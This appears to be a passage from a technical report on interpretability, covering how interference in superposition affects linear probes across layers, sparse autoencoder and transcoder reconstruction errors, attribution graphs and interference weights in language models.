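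The angle between a layer's write and the stream can't show what the layer erased. If a layer subtracts 6 percent of the entire stream, its write points exactly opposite to the stream, but features and interference shrink equally and their ratio stays the same, so erasing helps only if it is selective. The selective opposition that Patrawala and colleagues found between adjacent layers is more informative, though it may not have removed interference.

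### What contains interference

Normalization limits the size of each sublayer's input, and the residual connection preserves content, including noise. In an ordinary transformer, only the nonlinear steps within sublayers, or sublayer outputs that selectively cancel the noise, can remove it. The MLPs are the strongest candidates because the plateaus in GPT-2 Large depended on them, but plateaus are only indirect evidence of error correction.

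A feature can therefore become hard to read as other features accumulate in the stream, even if the feature itself is unchanged. It can also remain easy to read after losing its original direction, if a later layer has written it again, more strongly, along a new one.

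## Linear probes at different depths

Researchers can fit a linear probe at every layer of a trained model and compare how well the probes read the same feature. This comparison gives the most direct evidence on whether features stay readable in deep layers. But interference is only one of several things that affect a probe's accuracy, and a large change in interference can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

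### How interference affects a probe

Suppose a probe's output averages 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and interference adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in both cases. A common measure of accuracy is the *AUROC*, the probability that a random input with the feature scores higher than a random input without it. The difference between the two scores has mean 1 and variance 2σ², so

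AUROC = Φ(1/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Noise σ | AUROC | Inputs on the wrong side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | almost none |
| 0.2 | 0.9998 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 31% |

Interference could double from 0.1 to 0.2 between two layers while the AUROC fell by only 0.0002, so a flat curve near 1 doesn't show that interference has stayed constant. In the earlier 48-layer example, where every layer adds ten unrelated features to the residual stream, interference reaches about 0.35 by the last layer. The AUROC along the feature's own direction would be about 0.98 there, so steady accumulation could make the AUROC fall late in the network by only about 0.02.

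The formula also works in reverse. A reported AUROC gives an equivalent σ, which includes errors of every kind as well as interference.

### Why a trained probe can beat the feature's own direction

A probe can learn to cancel interference that it can predict. Suppose "this text contains computer code" is a strong feature with a value of 10, and its direction has an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for "French". Reading "French" along its own direction then gives a result that is 1 too high for every text with code. If half of all texts contain code and the remaining interference is 0.2, the AUROC is about 0.87. The vector

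v = (w_French − 0.1 w_code) / 0.99

has an overlap of exactly 1 with "French" and 0 with "code", so it raises the AUROC to above 0.999. Training finds vectors like this because they reduce the probe's errors.

When there are more features than dimensions, a probe cannot cancel all interference, because no vector can be perpendicular to all the other features and still respond to the one it should read. A trained probe therefore cancels the strongest and most common sources of interference and leaves the rest. If interference were equally strong in every direction, no probe could do better than one that points along the feature's own direction.

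Garg and colleagues show how far a probe vector can differ from the direction of its feature. In their construction, each feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to its own probe vector, while all the feature directions are nearly parallel to one another. Linear readouts still recover every feature, because recovery depends on each probe vector being nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. Such extreme arrangements need long vectors; if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, each probe vector has to point roughly along its feature's direction. Even so, a trained probe's vector is an unreliable estimate of a feature's direction.

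A probe can also use the helpful interference between correlated features that *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes. A probe for "December" may respond partly to "Christmas", which makes it more accurate on ordinary texts but less reliable on a text about Christmas shopping in July.

### How many features linear readouts can recover

Garg and colleagues' capacity results concern a single linear map that must recover all m features to within ε whenever at most k of them are active. For a fixed ε, a width proportional to k² log m is enough, and the width must be at least proportional to

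(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

For a fixed k, the required width grows only with the logarithm of m, so doubling the width roughly squares the number of features. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features. Far fewer can be active at once, because doubling k roughly quadruples the required width.

The proof of the lower limit starts from a square matrix of the overlaps between every probe vector and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most D, the width of the layer. A low-rank matrix cannot have ones on its diagonal and very small values everywhere else. Garg and colleagues apply this fact to every large enough subset of the features, which shows that if the layer is too narrow, some probe has overlaps larger than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input with these k features active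 gives an error above ε. Essentially the same limit holds if the readout only has to classify each feature as present or absent, and adding a constant and a function such as ReLU to each probe doesn't remove the limit.

Nonlinear methods need much less width than linear ones because they can identify which features are active and subtract their effects. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a million features with 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, up to unknown constant factors. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could therefore contain enough information to identify every active feature, even though no linear map recovers them all on every input. Individual probes may still work well on typical inputs, where linear recovery needs much less width.

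### What probes find at each layer

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method with image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a probe for an image's category was wrong 99 percent of the time on the raw pixels, 94 percent after the first residual block and 31 percent after the last. The error fell at almost every step. But this is weak evidence about properties that a model does not have to output, because the network's final layer is a linear classifier for the same categories, and training therefore pushes the deep layers toward this result.

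In language models, probe accuracy often peaks before the last layer. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven Qwen2.5 models. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the answer, such as the branch of the military in which someone served, so the wording alone was little help in telling them apart. Probes on the first layer were barely better than chance. With 100,000 labelled examples, the best layer in every model was 64 to 80 percent of the way through, and accuracy then fell. The AUROC at the last layer was 0.084 below that of the best layer in the smallest model (24 layers) and 0.018 below in the largest (80 layers).

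The 80-layer model did not lose the most, as it should have if depth alone determined interference. It is also about nine times as wide, which reduces the interference from a given number of active features about threefold. Its best AUROC was about 0.94, so a loss of 0.018 corresponds to a rise of about 10 percent in the equivalent σ over the last 16 layers. With a per-layer gain of 1, noise grows as the square root of depth and would rise by a similar amount, 12 percent, between layers 64 and 80. In the smallest model, the equivalent σ rose by roughly 60 percent, while square-root growth would give only 22 percent. Steady accumulation could therefore explain the decline in the largest model but not in the smallest.

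Probes for other properties give different patterns. *AdaptiveK* (2025) predicts how complex a text is, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicts how many more tokens a model will write while solving a maths problem. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tests for social bias that particular words reveal, and *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) tests which task an input belongs to.

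| Property | Model | Where probes did best | Decline after the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | 64 to 80 percent of depth | AUROC lower by 0.018 to 0.085 |
| Complexity of a text | Gemma-2-2B | layer 22 of 26 | correlation down from 0.814 to 0.801 |
| Number of tokens still to come | Qwen3-4B | the last third | none |
| Social bias | GPT-2 Small and BERT | often layer 1 or 2 | AUROC lower by 0.009 to 0.060 |
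| Type of task | GPT-2 Medium | the final layers | none |

On easier test data, the bias probes had an AUROC of about 1 at every layer. The decline appeared only on harder data, which is expected because small amounts of noise hardly affect AUROC.

How researchers set up the probe can also change accuracy more than a late decline does. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models on 24 text classification tasks. Probing the residual stream at 60 percent of depth instead of at the end improved accuracy by half a percentage point on average, but lowered it by 1.1 points in one model. Probing the normalized MLP input at the same depth improved accuracy by 2.4 points on average.

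Normalization cannot improve the signal-to-noise ratio of a single token's readout, but these probes read an average over all the tokens of a text. Tokens with very long vectors dominate that average unless normalization first rescales each token to a standard size, which probably accounts for part of the extra two points. A late decline of half a point could just as easily come from such details of normalization and averaging.

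Accuracy can recover in later layers after a decline. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well each layer captures the meaning of sentences. On most kinds of task, performance rose until the middle layers, fell, and then recovered near the final layers. If accumulated interference caused the dip, later layers must have removed it or written the information again more strongly.

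*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the relationship between depth and linear representation as an open problem. Mathematical arguments that training favours linear representations apply only to the last layer, because a linear map turns that layer's activations into token scores. But most of the experiments reviewed in the survey find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Probes for sentiment perform best there and worse in later layers, while probes for times and places stop improving about halfway through the network.

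### Why accuracy can rise while noise accumulates

A probe's accuracy depends on the ratio of a feature's contribution to the noise, so accuracy can rise while noise grows if the contribution grows faster. Suppose that at layer 10 a model has only partly computed whether a review is sarcastic, so the readout differs by 0.2 between sarcastic and sincere reviews, with noise of 0.1. The equivalent σ is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.92. By layer 30, the noise has doubled to 0.2, but the difference has grown to 1, which raises the AUROC to 0.9998.

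A linear probe's accuracy can rise with depth even when information is lost, because a layer can make the remaining information easier to extract. Raw pixels contain everything a network could learn about the category of an image, but a linear probe can extract almost none of it. Alain and Bengio point to the *data processing inequality*, which implies that a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer it was computed from. In a transformer, this theorem applies to all the tokens together, because attention can add information from other tokens to a single token's vector.

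Rising accuracy for properties that a model computes gradually is therefore poor evidence that interference stays small. Properties that are readable from the start make a better test, because later layers have less to add. The social bias probes in the table come closest to such a test, since individual words reveal the bias, and they were often most accurate in the first two layers. This would be consistent with a build-up of interference, but accuracy may also fall because later layers don't use that information.

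### Possible causes of a late decline

Four changes could make a feature harder for a probe to read in late layers. Researchers can partly separate them by comparing three probes at a late layer: one trained on an earlier layer, and a linear and a nonlinear probe trained on the late layer itself.

| Cause | Probe from an earlier layer | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| More interference | worse | worse | may recover part of the loss |
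| Information discarded | worse | worse | worse |
| Direction has moved | worse | as good as before | as good as before |
| Encoding has become nonlinear | worse | worse | as good as before |

Interference and discarded information can give the same results on all three probes. To tell them apart, a researcher could measure the gap between the average readouts for texts with and without the feature, and the spread of readouts within each group. These measurements should use the residual stream before normalization and probe vectors of equal length. Interference increases the spread but leaves the gap unchanged, while discarding the feature shrinks the gap. If interference is responsible, the errors should also depend on which unrelated features are active, and each of those features should push the readout in the same direction every time.

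The best evidence that late layers specialise comes from vision models. Odonnat and colleagues probed a model on images unlike its training data and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers. After they fine-tuned the model on those images, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. The number of layers hadn't changed, so depth alone does not explain the original decline. The final layers had apparently specialised in the original training task. Language models could behave similarly, since their final layers mainly refine the prediction of the next token.

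Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, also found evidence that interference is not worst in late layers. The weights of Pythia models suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. This result covers only the neurons inside the MLPs, so interference could still accumulate in the residual stream.

**A concept's direction can change with depth.** *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares a concept's direction where it begins to form with its direction after it has formed. Across 493 combinations of concepts and models, the average cosine similarity was 0.285. A probe that kept the old direction would pick up 0.285 of the feature's contribution. If the noise stayed at 0.2, the equivalent σ would rise to 0.7 and the AUROC would fall from 0.9998 to 0.84, although the feature would be as readable as before.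 *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the tuned lens, a method for reading a model's predictions from intermediate layers, fits a separate map for each layer because directions change in this way.

A change in a feature's direction between layers cannot explain the declines in the table of layer-by-layer results, because those studies trained a new probe at every layer. A large change in the activations also need not affect a probe trained before the change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which compares an old and a new probe across models instead of layers, points out that activations can move in every direction perpendicular to a probe's vector without changing its score.

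**Nonlinear encoding.** Lee and colleagues' survey includes evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the position on the circle identifies each day exactly, but a linear probe for the day's number explains at most 66 percent of the variance. The survey's examples of nonlinear encoding come most often from the last layer, so nonlinear encoding is a plausible cause of late declines in probe performance.

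In Wu and Wei's tests of truth probes, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not improve the AUROC on average across 13 models (the mean change was −0.001). However, they made this comparison at the layer chosen for the linear probe, so it doesn't show whether a nonlinear probe would have avoided the decline at the last layer.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues show that these comparisons can distinguish the causes. They used probes during training to reduce a model's use of particular concepts, then checked whether the concepts were still readable. In most settings, a refitted linear probe recovered the concept, so only its direction had changed. In their vision experiments, two of the methods left information that could be recovered by a quadratic probe, which also uses products of activation entries.

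A linear probe can also score poorly because the researcher chose the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99 percent at identifying whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The two descriptions contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but the model represented only the second one linearly.

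### Checking that a probe measures the model

Some of a probe's success comes from its own ability to fit labels. A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions can fit any labels for up to 4,097 examples, unless the activations line up in an unusual way. Researchers therefore test probes on examples left out of training, but this doesn't rule out shortcuts. If every French text in the data is about cooking, a probe that detects cooking will appear to detect French.

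Control labels measure how much a probe can learn on its own. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, the same one at every occurrence, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the model's training depends on these labels, so a high score shows that the probe is memorising words. This control is especially important when comparing linear and nonlinear probes. If a nonlinear probe improves on a linear one as much for the control labels as for the real ones, the improvement comes from its greater capacity.

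*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a different control for one of its tests. The probe must score at least 10 percentage points higher than a classifier that is given only which words a text contains. An untrained network is another useful baseline. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8 to 2 percent.

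Probe performance also depends on the number of labelled examples. In Wu and Wei's experiments, single-layer probes on the smallest model needed about 1,800 examples to get halfway from chance to their best performance, compared with about 15 on the largest. With a few hundred examples, researchers could easily conclude that a feature in a small model is unreadable when the probe is just badly fitted.

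### Decodability and representation

A linear probe can predict a property almost perfectly even when that property accounts for very little of the variance in the activations. Suppose an activation has 768 independent entries of equal variance, and one of them is the property of interest. A linear probe can predict the property with an R² (share of its variance explained) of 1, but the property accounts for only 0.13 percent of the total variance in the activations.

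Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use this difference to define a *linear world model*. They write the activations as

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x)

where z contains a chosen set of properties, rescaled to be uncorrelated and have unit variance, μ is a constant vector and ε is everything that no linear function of those properties can predict. The network has a linear world model of the properties if the variance of ε is small compared with that of Wz. To test this, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the probe and predict the activations from the properties. This *reverse R²* is close to 1 for a linear world model, but it can be close to 0 even when the ordinary, forward R² is 1.

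They first tried this on a small network whose inputs depended on two known numbers. An untrained network with about 100 features had a forward R² of nearly 1, because a linear combination of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function of the inputs. The reverse R² of wide untrained networks was about 0.2. In networks with 1,024 features trained to output the two numbers, it was 0.78, or 0.99 when the training also penalised large weights. The forward R² was 1 in both cases, so an ordinary probe could not have told these networks apart.

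Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a vision model, on 20,000 drawings of people and animals in two visual styles. Probes recovered the figures' 12 position coordinates with a forward R² of 0.88, but the reverse R² was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for a version with random weights. No set of 12 properties could have given a reverse R² of 1, because the activations vary along more than 12 directions. In one of the two styles, the maximum was 0.61, and the measured value was about a third of that. In larger DINOv3 models, probes recovered the positions more accurately (higher forward R²), but the positions explained less of the variation in the activations (lower reverse R²).

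This is a much stricter standard than the linear representation hypothesis, which allows features to share the space with many others. If a thousand equally strong features are all perfectly linear, any twelve of them account for only about 1 percent of the variance. Superposition therefore predicts a low reverse R². Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives too little weight to rare features and features in superposition. Their results undermine the inference that a representation is organised around a property because a probe for that property succeeds, but they are not evidence against linear features.

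Even a feature with its own direction may not affect the model's output. Lee and colleagues separate the *formation* of a representation, which probes can test, from its *use*, which must be tested by changing the activation and observing the effect on the output. They propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, layer, feature and data. On this view, a successful probe at layer 20 supports a claim about that layer only, and the claim stands even if a probe fails at layer 60.

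### Probes on unfamiliar data

Superposition can make probes fail on new combinations of features. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. A researcher trains a probe to detect feature 1 using two groups of inputs, one with features 1 and 2 and the other with features 2 and 3. The line that separates these groups by the widest margin runs midway between them. An input with features 1 and 3 falls on that line, so the probe can't classify it. A probe along feature 1's own direction would have classified all three combinations correctly, but nothing in the training data favored that direction.

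Barin-Pacela and colleagues held out combinations of features in the same way and found that probes that were perfect on familiar combinations failed on new ones. Probes that cancel interference can also fail, for a related reason, because they learn to cancel only the features that appear in their training data.

Real probes also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.998 for probes of intent at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B on the kinds of data they were trained on. On datasets left out of training, the best type of probe averaged 0.918. The equivalent σ roughly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.51, at the same layer of the same model. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for whether a model's answer was correct often failed on new kinds of tasks, but probes trained on those tasks worked well, so the information was still there but its relationship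 to the activations had changed. Such a failure in a deep layer could easily be mistaken for a loss of information with depth.

The layer-by-layer evidence comes from vision models. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained new probes on datasets that differed to varying degrees from a model's original training images. The more a dataset differed, the worse probes on the final layers performed compared with probes on the middle layers. Because new probes were trained for each dataset, this suggests that the final layers are specialised for the original training images.

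Odonnat and colleagues tested more directly whether errors grow, by training probes on clean images and testing them on blurred or noisy versions. As the corruption became more severe, the best layer moved earlier in the network. The corruption is a perturbation from outside the network, and the final layers may have amplified it relative to the differences between categories, which would mean a gain above 1. But probes on the final layers may also have relied more on details found only in clean images. Measuring how far the corruption moved the activations at each layer, relative to the distance between categories, would help distinguish the two explanations.

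## Testing whether activations are sums of linear features

A successful probe shows that one feature can be read linearly from an activation, but not what makes up the rest of it. A stronger claim is that the whole activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, with only a few features active on any one input. If this is true and researchers know the directions, they should be able to replace the activation with a sparse sum of them and leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

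### Replacing one layer and replacing all of them

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild the activations at one point in a network, but it doesn't describe how a layer computes new features from old ones. A *transcoder* takes the input of an MLP sublayer and predicts the sublayer's output as a sum of a few learned directions. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each learned unit, or latent, takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

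Researchers can measure each layer's error separately by calculating that layer's reconstruction from the original model's activations. To test whether the errors build up, they have to replace all the layers at once, so that every reconstruction after the first starts from an input that already contains errors.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for two of Anthropic's models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, of which about 88 were active on each token. When it replaced every MLP and attention ran as usual, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably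 higher.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the error at each layer for replacements of both MLP and attention sublayers. The fit was worst for attention in the middle layers, so error does not simply rise with depth when sublayers are replaced separately. The table also includes Vompa's result for a standard SAE.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
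| One activation replaced, at layer 18 | Qwen3-4B | loss rises from 1.98 to 2.08 |
| Each sublayer measured separately | chess transformer | error below 30 percent of the output's length, at least 60 percent of variance explained |
| Each MLP measured separately | 18-layer model | average normalized error of 11.5 percent |
| Each MLP measured separately | Claude 3.5 Haiku | average normalized error of 21.7 percent |
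| All MLPs replaced together | 18-layer model | same next token on 50 percent of selected prompts |

The drop to 50 percent does not by itself prove that errors compound. Suppose the error in each MLP output has 11.5 percent of that output's squared length, and that outputs and errors are unrelated from layer to layer. The squared lengths of the outputs then add, as do those of the errors, so the total error still has 11.5 percent of the squared length of the summed outputs. Its length is about 34 percent of theirs, which might be enough to change an uncertain prediction even if no layer amplified earlier errors.

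A second test by Ameisen and colleagues gives better evidence of compounding. They made the same change to the activations of the original model and of a replacement, then compared the effects at later layers. They added the missing part of each reconstruction back as a constant, so that the two models agreed exactly before the change, and held the attention weights fixed in both. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared difference of about 0.4, which is what a cosine of 0.8 gives when both effects have the same length. Over further layers, the directions gradually drifted apart and the lengths diverged much faster. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the lengths diverged because the replacement used fixed normalization divisors, which could not rescale a growing perturbation.

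### The tool's error can grow when interference does not

A replacement model's per-layer gain g and fresh error η can both differ from those of the network it approximates. Suppose the original network has g = 0.9 and η = 0.01. After 17 layers, its interference has levelled off at about 0.02. If the replacement has g = 1.05 and η = 0.1, its error after 17 layers is about 0.64. A researcher who saw only the replacement fail might conclude that features become unreadable in deep layers, even though they stay almost free of interference in the original network.

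Transcoders are trained to match an MLP's outputs on ordinary activations, not its responses to small changes, so they can easily get the gain wrong. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the Jacobians of transcoders matched those of the MLPs they replace mainly on latents that copy a single MLP neuron. A replacement with the wrong Jacobian may preserve or amplify small errors that the original layer would remove.

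Adding the reconstruction error back hides this problem. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a *full* replacement model, which runs on the reconstructions alone, from a *local* one, which also adds back each layer's reconstruction error. On the prompt used to compute those errors, a local model reproduces the original output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that its latents alone are enough to produce that output.

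Ameisen and colleagues use local models to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. Error terms appear in these graphs as nodes with no inputs, because the replacement does not explain them. In the graph for one deliberately garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

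The graphs allow a rough estimate of how gaps accumulate along a path. The *completeness score* measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from latents or the text, and the *replacement score* measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the text. Shi and colleagues compare the scores of two kinds of transcoder with the same total number of latents:

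| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average number of steps from text to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness raised to the power of the number of steps | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last row, calculated by assuming that every step loses the same share, nearly matches the replacement scores. The two tools therefore explain almost the same share of each step, and the cross-layer transcoder does better mainly because its paths are shorter.

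But the original model may not use the shorter paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at layer 1. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this risk on a small logical network with a known circuit. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, a result that common sparsity penalties favored. Such a graph can leave out the steps at which the original model could amplify or correct errors.

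Shi and colleagues also describe circuits that Marks and colleagues built from SAE latents. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, but removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This may be because the stream carries everything the model has computed so far, while each sublayer only adds to it.

### What sparse reconstructions leave out

If the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct were random noise, it would be little evidence about how the network represents features. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors in GPT-2 changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same length did. This is weak evidence that SAEs miss something important, because Lee and Heimersheim later showed that the effect was not unusually large when compared with a more realistic baseline than random directions.

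Engels and colleagues, in work that Shi and colleagues review, studied the errors more directly by using linear regression to predict the error vector from the original activation. The average R² across the vector's entries was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are systematic.

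An error can be predictable without containing an unknown feature. If an SAE shrinks every activation h by 10 percent, the error is exactly 0.1h, and a regression can predict it perfectly. A missing feature also leaves a predictable error, provided that a linear readout can recover the feature from h. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable part shrank in wider SAEs with the same number of active latents, as it should if wider SAEs pick up missing features. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their length.

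For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance that an SAE with n latents leaves unexplained as

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

The formula gives about 31 percent for 16,000 latents and 22 percent for a million. Its value never falls below 18.6 percent, but that floor is an extrapolation beyond the SAE sizes tested.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the remainder combines missing features, a dense component that no small set of directions can describe, and errors that the SAE itself introduces. A control by Gao and colleagues makes a dense component plausible. Doubling the number of latents reduced the part of the error that depends on SAE size by about 16 percent on GPT-2 activations, but by only about 3 percent on random data with no sparse structure. If part of each activation resembles such data, a larger SAE will hardly reduce the error on that part.

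Interference in the network also contributes to the floor, because an SAE has to read its latents from overlapping directions. In the example at the start of the report, forty active features in 4,096 dimensions produced interference of about 0.1. An SAE that knew all the directions and which features were active, and read each value along the feature's own direction, would therefore miss about 1 percent of the activation's squared length, far below the fitted 18.6 percent. The true contribution could be larger because real features are neither random nor equally strong, but Shi and colleagues point out that no known bound on interference explains the floor.

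Curved structure is another possible source of error. If a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, an SAE that has one latent for each of twelve evenly spaced directions, and activates only the nearest, misses about 2 percent of the squared length on average. Two coordinates would describe the circle exactly. In tests by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs needed far more latents to represent such curves than the curves had dimensions.

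But a curved shape doesn't rule out linear features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a small network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities. Its representations formed a map, and linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities not used to train the probes with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 percent to 93 percent when only the coordinate directions were kept, and to 22 percent when those directions were removed. The network was using linear features, but they weren't sparse, because each coordinate has a value for every city.

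### Why explained variance is a poor test

A replacement for a model's activations can miss much of their variance and still preserve the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and corrected the output with one learned linear map. Their replacement reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the originals. Shi and colleagues report that, at one site in another model, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for that direction.

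A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the latents are the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data that were sparse sums of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common kinds of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but found only three of the directions. A third kind found 99.9 percent of the directions. Researchers can therefore fail to find features solely because of which SAE they chose, even when the strong linear claim is true.

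For real models, researchers can check whether a second training run finds the same latents. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski increased the number of latents in a transcoder from about 32,000 to a million, but the number with a close match in another run rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. So most of the added latents are poor candidates for a fixed list of missing features, although latents that differ between runs might still describe the same part of activation space.

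Many of the latents that did recur matched individual neurons. In two of the models tested, such latents were almost absent in early layers but accounted for more than half of all latent activity from about the middle onward. This is compatible with earlier evidence that Pythia's early MLP layers use more superposition than later ones. It also means a transcoder may describe early and late layers quite differently, which makes its errors harder to compare across depth.

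### Interference weights

Even with the correct features at every layer, the connections between them can be misleading. The direct connection from feature A to a later feature B, called a *virtual weight*, is the overlap v_B·w_A, where w_A is the direction that A writes and v_B is the vector that reads B. Because many directions share the same space, A and B usually have a nonzero virtual weight even if a connection between them serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these accidental connections *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

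Suppose B depends on ten earlier features, each with a virtual weight of 0.05, and another million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The random features' virtual weights onto B are typically about 0.016 in size, but about 700 of them exceed 0.05 by chance. The network can still compute B accurately because few of the random features are active at once. When all ten real inputs are active, they contribute a total of 0.5, while forty active random features typically contribute a total of about 0.1. But a researcher who lists B's strongest connections will find about seventy accidental ones for each real one.

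Such a list becomes much less accurate with depth. If every feature has 10 real and 700 accidental connections to the layer before it, about 1 in 70 one-step connections is real. For two-step paths the share is about 1 in 5,000, and for three-step paths about 1 in 360,000. The number of false paths grows rapidly even though the error in the network's own readouts stays the same.

Olah and colleagues demonstrated interference weights in networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two such networks from different starting points, the useful weights matched but the interference weights did not. In a more complicated network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights had similar sizes, so no size cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in them.

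Interference weights also seem to occur in language models. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 latents in the 18-layer model, using about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive virtual weights, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together, so these weights probably never affected the model's computation on that text.

Researchers can filter these weights by how often the latents are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight V from latent i to latent j by

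E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where a_i and a_j are the latents' activations and E is the average over many tokens. This removes connections between latents that never occur together. It also hides genuine inhibition, since a latent that successfully switches another off will rarely be active at the same time.

An attribution graph for a single prompt avoids most of the problem because it includes only active latents, but its conclusions hold only for that prompt. Interference weights remain in the network, and an unusual or adversarial input can activate them. Olah and colleagues therefore leave open whether safety research can ignore these weights.

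Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split weights instead of activations. They divided the weights of a four-layer language model into simple parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed on any one input. They aimed to train the parts so that removing any combination of the unneeded ones would leave the output unchanged. This only partly succeeded, because a determined search still found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has yet tested whether the method separates real connections from interference in a network where both are known.

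### Overlap that helps

The estimates of accidental connections treat overlaps as random, but training can arrange them usefully. Suppose two features always occur together with the same value f, and a network stores both along one vector w of length 1/√2. Then h = 2fw, and reading either feature along w gives

w·h = f/2 + f/2 = f

The readout is exact, but half of it comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature, so the signal-to-noise ratio is only 1 by the definition used so far.

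*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* extends this idea to many features. If their values vary along no more directions than the layer has dimensions, the best linear arrangement makes the interference in feature i equal to (1 − ‖w_i‖²)f_i, exactly the amount missing from the feature's own contribution. The vectors can also be shorter, with squared lengths that add up to 800 instead of about 10,000 for 10,000 features in 800 dimensions. Training that penalises large weights therefore favours such arrangements.

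One test of whether activations are sums of linear features used small autoencoders trained to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. The readout for "Beatles" was close to zero when the word appeared alone. In real passages, the readout explained more than half of the variance because related words, such as the band members' surnames, contributed to it. Context improved the readout in 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles".

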